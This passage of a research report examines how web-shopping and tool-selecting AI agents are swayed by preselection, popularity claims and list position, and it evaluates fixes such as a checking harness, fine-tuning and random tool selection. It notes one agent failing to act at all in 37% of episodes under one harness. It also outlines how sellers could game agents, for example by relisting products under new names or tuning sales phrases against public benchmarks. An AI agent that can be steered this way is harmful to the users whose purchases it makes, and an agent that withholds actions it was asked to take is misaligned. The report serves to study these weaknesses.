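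More caution can also make an agent fail to act when it should. On tasks that called for a single action, GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of cases with its usual harness, ZCode, and in 29% with another harness, Inspect. But it failed to act at all in 1% of cases with ZCode and 37% with Inspect, so its overall failure rate was nearly the same with both.

### Training

A procedure helps only if the model can follow it. On 16 tasks in CAVEAT's retail shop, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, never bought the best product with the ordinary harness. With CAVEAT-Harness, it did so in 2 of 48 episodes (4.2%). Li and colleagues therefore trained the model to follow the procedure, producing CAVEAT-27B.

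Qwen's training had two stages. First, GPT-5.6-Sol used the harness in a separate, simpler shop, and Qwen was trained on the runs that ended in the best purchase. These runs rarely showed how to recover from the mistakes a weaker model makes, such as opening the wrong page. In the second stage, Qwen therefore attempted four laptop tasks in CAVEAT's retail shop, and Sol provided the action it would have taken at each point Qwen reached. Qwen was then trained on those corrections.

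With the harness, CAVEAT-27B bought the best product in 11 of 48 episodes (22.9%). The test covered four product types that were not in its training, but it used the same shop as the laptop tasks. In the lodging marketplace, which was new to the model, it succeeded in 2 of 12 episodes, compared with none for the original Qwen.

CAVEAT-27B improved only modestly, since it still failed in more than three quarters of episodes. The method also requires a stronger model as a teacher and practice shops where the best purchase is already known. Testing CAVEAT-27B with the ordinary harness would show whether it learned better shopping habits or mainly how to use the checking tool.

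#### Learning from its own choices

Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma2 models without a stronger teacher. The models played the button game described earlier, writing out their reasoning before each press. Training then made them more likely to repeat the reasoning and choices that earned higher rewards.

Before training, the 2-billion-parameter model tried about four of the ten buttons in 50 presses. After 30,000 training updates, it tried about five. When training also gave an extra point of reward for pressing an untried button, it tried about seven. Both versions of the training brought the model's total reward closer to what it would have earned by always pressing the best button.

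Training made the small model less likely to choose the button that appeared most often in its history. When the history contained up to ten repetitions of a button, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%. With many more repetitions, the model still often chose the most frequent button.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. However, they measured that gap in the 27-billion-parameter model and trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter ones. The trained models explored more and earned more reward, but this does not show that they became more likely to act on a correct calculation.

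Simpler methods did at least as well. Making a model press every button once at the start improved its results more than any other exploration method did. Training on 32,000 games played by the UCB algorithm let the small model match the algorithm's performance. But a shopping agent cannot try each of 2,112 products, and researchers have no comparable algorithm for choosing a good laptop from product pages.

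Longer reasoning also improved training. When allowed to write up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) before each press instead of 256, the small model performed about as well after training as the 9-billion-parameter model. At roughly 500 tokens per press, a game requires 25,000 tokens, so generating practice games can take most of the training time.

The researchers also trained a model to play noughts and crosses, raising its average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1. They trained separately for each game, so the results do not show whether learning to explore buttons would help a model with shopping. Also, unlike in shopping, nobody profited from the model's choice of button. If developers rewarded shopping agents for trying unfamiliar products, sellers could list the same product under new names.

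### Stronger models and more reasoning

A user can switch to a stronger model or raise the reasoning effort without designing a new procedure. In CAVEAT's steered retail shop, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's optimal purchase rate from 51.7% to 90.0%. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3% at high. These gains are less likely than the harness's to be specific to the benchmark, because nobody designed general reasoning to fix CAVEAT's failures.

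Larger models did better in the newer family. At low reasoning effort, the small GPT-5.6-Luna never bought the best product, while the medium-sized Terra bought it in 11.7% of episodes and the large Sol in 51.7%. None of the three sizes of the older GPT-5 ever bought it. An agent can also avoid the favoured products and still choose badly. Luna bought one of them in only 13.3% of episodes, but almost all its other purchases were poor.

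In the large steered catalogues, Sol never bought the best product with the ordinary harness, even at high reasoning effort. CAVEAT-Harness still helped at that effort, so it seems to address a part of the problem that more reasoning does not.

#### Signals that reasoning does not weaken

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, released in September 2026, tested whether reasoning protects agents from a satisfaction label as well as from the preselected products described earlier. The label marked one of two products as having the highest customer satisfaction. Six models made 21,600 choices in a simulated grocery store. The table shows how often they chose the promoted product. A rate of 50% would mean the promotion had no effect.

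| Signal and models | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected, all six models | 92% | 86% |
| Preselected, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Satisfaction label, all six models | 96% | 98% |
| Satisfaction label, GPT-5.4-mini | 91% | 99% |

Reasoning reduced the effect of preselection mainly in the larger models and increased the effect of the label mainly in the smaller ones. The larger models already chose the labelled product almost every time, so reasoning could not increase the label's effect on them much. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose it in every trial with or without reasoning.

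According to the researchers, reasoning redirects the influence of a website's design but does not remove it. But the agents may have been weighing the signals sensibly. A preselected box is little evidence of a product's quality, while a label reporting high customer satisfaction is a good reason to buy the product if the label is true and the user has stated no preference. The agents could not know that the researchers had assigned the labels regardless of quality. Researchers could test whether reasoning makes agents too trusting by placing the label on a product whose reviews reveal a serious fault.

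Popularity claims can mislead strong models even when a test has a correct answer. According to *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), phrases such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points for every model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro. In two of the study's tests, changing the position of the options shifted Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points.

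Buecheler and colleagues found a similar contrast in two older models. GPT-4o accepted a much smaller premium for a product listed first than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but a recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8% of the price to GPT-4o and only 8.4% to GPT-4o mini. Price sensitivity can't explain the larger premium, because GPT-4o is more price-sensitive, which lowers its figures. The contrast does not hold in every model family. The same recommendation was worth 1.6% to Claude Sonnet and 4.0% to the smaller Claude Haiku.

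Some stronger models therefore seem better at ignoring a product's position than at questioning a claim about its popularity or expert support. Sellers could adapt by relying more on such claims, which are also easier to change than a product's place in the search results.

### Changing the options an agent sees

Software can also take part of the choice away from the agent. Blankenstein and colleagues did this for tools that can do the same job, such as weather services. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the tools that can handle the request. Software then picks one of them at random, and the agent sees only that tool.

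With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced the average bias from 0.380 to 0.094, on a scale where 0 means every service and list position gets an equal share. Bias towards particular services fell from 0.338 to 0.108, and towards positions from 0.422 to 0.079. Random selection equalises shares almost automatically, so the harder test is whether the filter finds the right tools.

The researchers tested the filter on 1,000 requests with eight candidate tools each, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it kept, 99.6% were suitable. But it kept only 88.6% of the suitable ones, and 77.2% when just two were suitable. The filter also adds a model call to every request. In the main experiment, one weather service remained underused, perhaps because GPT-4.1 mini had trouble using it even when it was the only choice.

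Changes that were easier to make had less effect. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature setting from 0 to 2, which makes its output more random, reduced its average bias from about 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the instructions changed which services the model favoured but did not make it choose evenly. Shuffling the list prevents any service from benefiting by always being listed first. However, an agent that always takes the first option will then choose a service at random, which is fairer to the services but no more likely to suit the user.

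Random selection works for interchangeable tools but would be a poor way to buy products. In the earlier model with ratings and inspection reports, following honest ratings was clearly better than choosing at random. If a shop hid the ratings and selected products at random, it would remove the agent's bias but also the useful information in the ratings.

Tool providers could also exploit the filter. Once a tool had passed the filter, a more attractive description would no longer bring it extra requests, but listing it again under another name would. If five providers each list one suitable tool, each gets 20% of the requests. If one of them then lists its tool under four more names, it has five of the nine listings and gets 56%.

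### Untested proposals

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* proposes that websites add machine-readable labels to preselected options and popularity badges so that agents can recognise and discount them. Labels alone might have little effect, since agents in CAVEAT still bought many of the products in labelled sponsored slots. A platform that profits from a badge also has little reason to label it clearly unless a regulator requires it.

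The same work recommends that companies log their agents' choices and look for shifts when a website changes. This could reveal that a new layout affected purchases, but it would miss a bias that was there from the start.

Developers could also publish a choice profile for each shopping agent, showing how strongly ratings, badges, list position and other signals affect its purchases. Buecheler and colleagues' benchmark already provides something similar, listing how much extra a model will accept for each sales phrase. Users could compare agents before choosing one, and developers could check whether an update had made an agent easier to influence. The researchers measured these profiles but did not test whether publishing them would lead to better purchases.

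A useful profile would have to cover the finished product in the conditions where people use it. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. When they gave it the product details as structured data, the premium it accepted for a best-selling product rose from 2.0% to 10.8% of the price. Wording also affected the premium GPT-4o accepted, which ranged from 2.3% to 8.0% across twelve truthful rewrites of one product description.

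Published profiles would also help sellers choose what to write. In a trial with five pairs of headphones, the researchers measured nine phrases, picked the strongest and tested it again. It was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average phrase, or about $17 on a $130 pair. Keeping the profiles secret would offer limited protection, because sellers can run the public benchmark on any model they can access.
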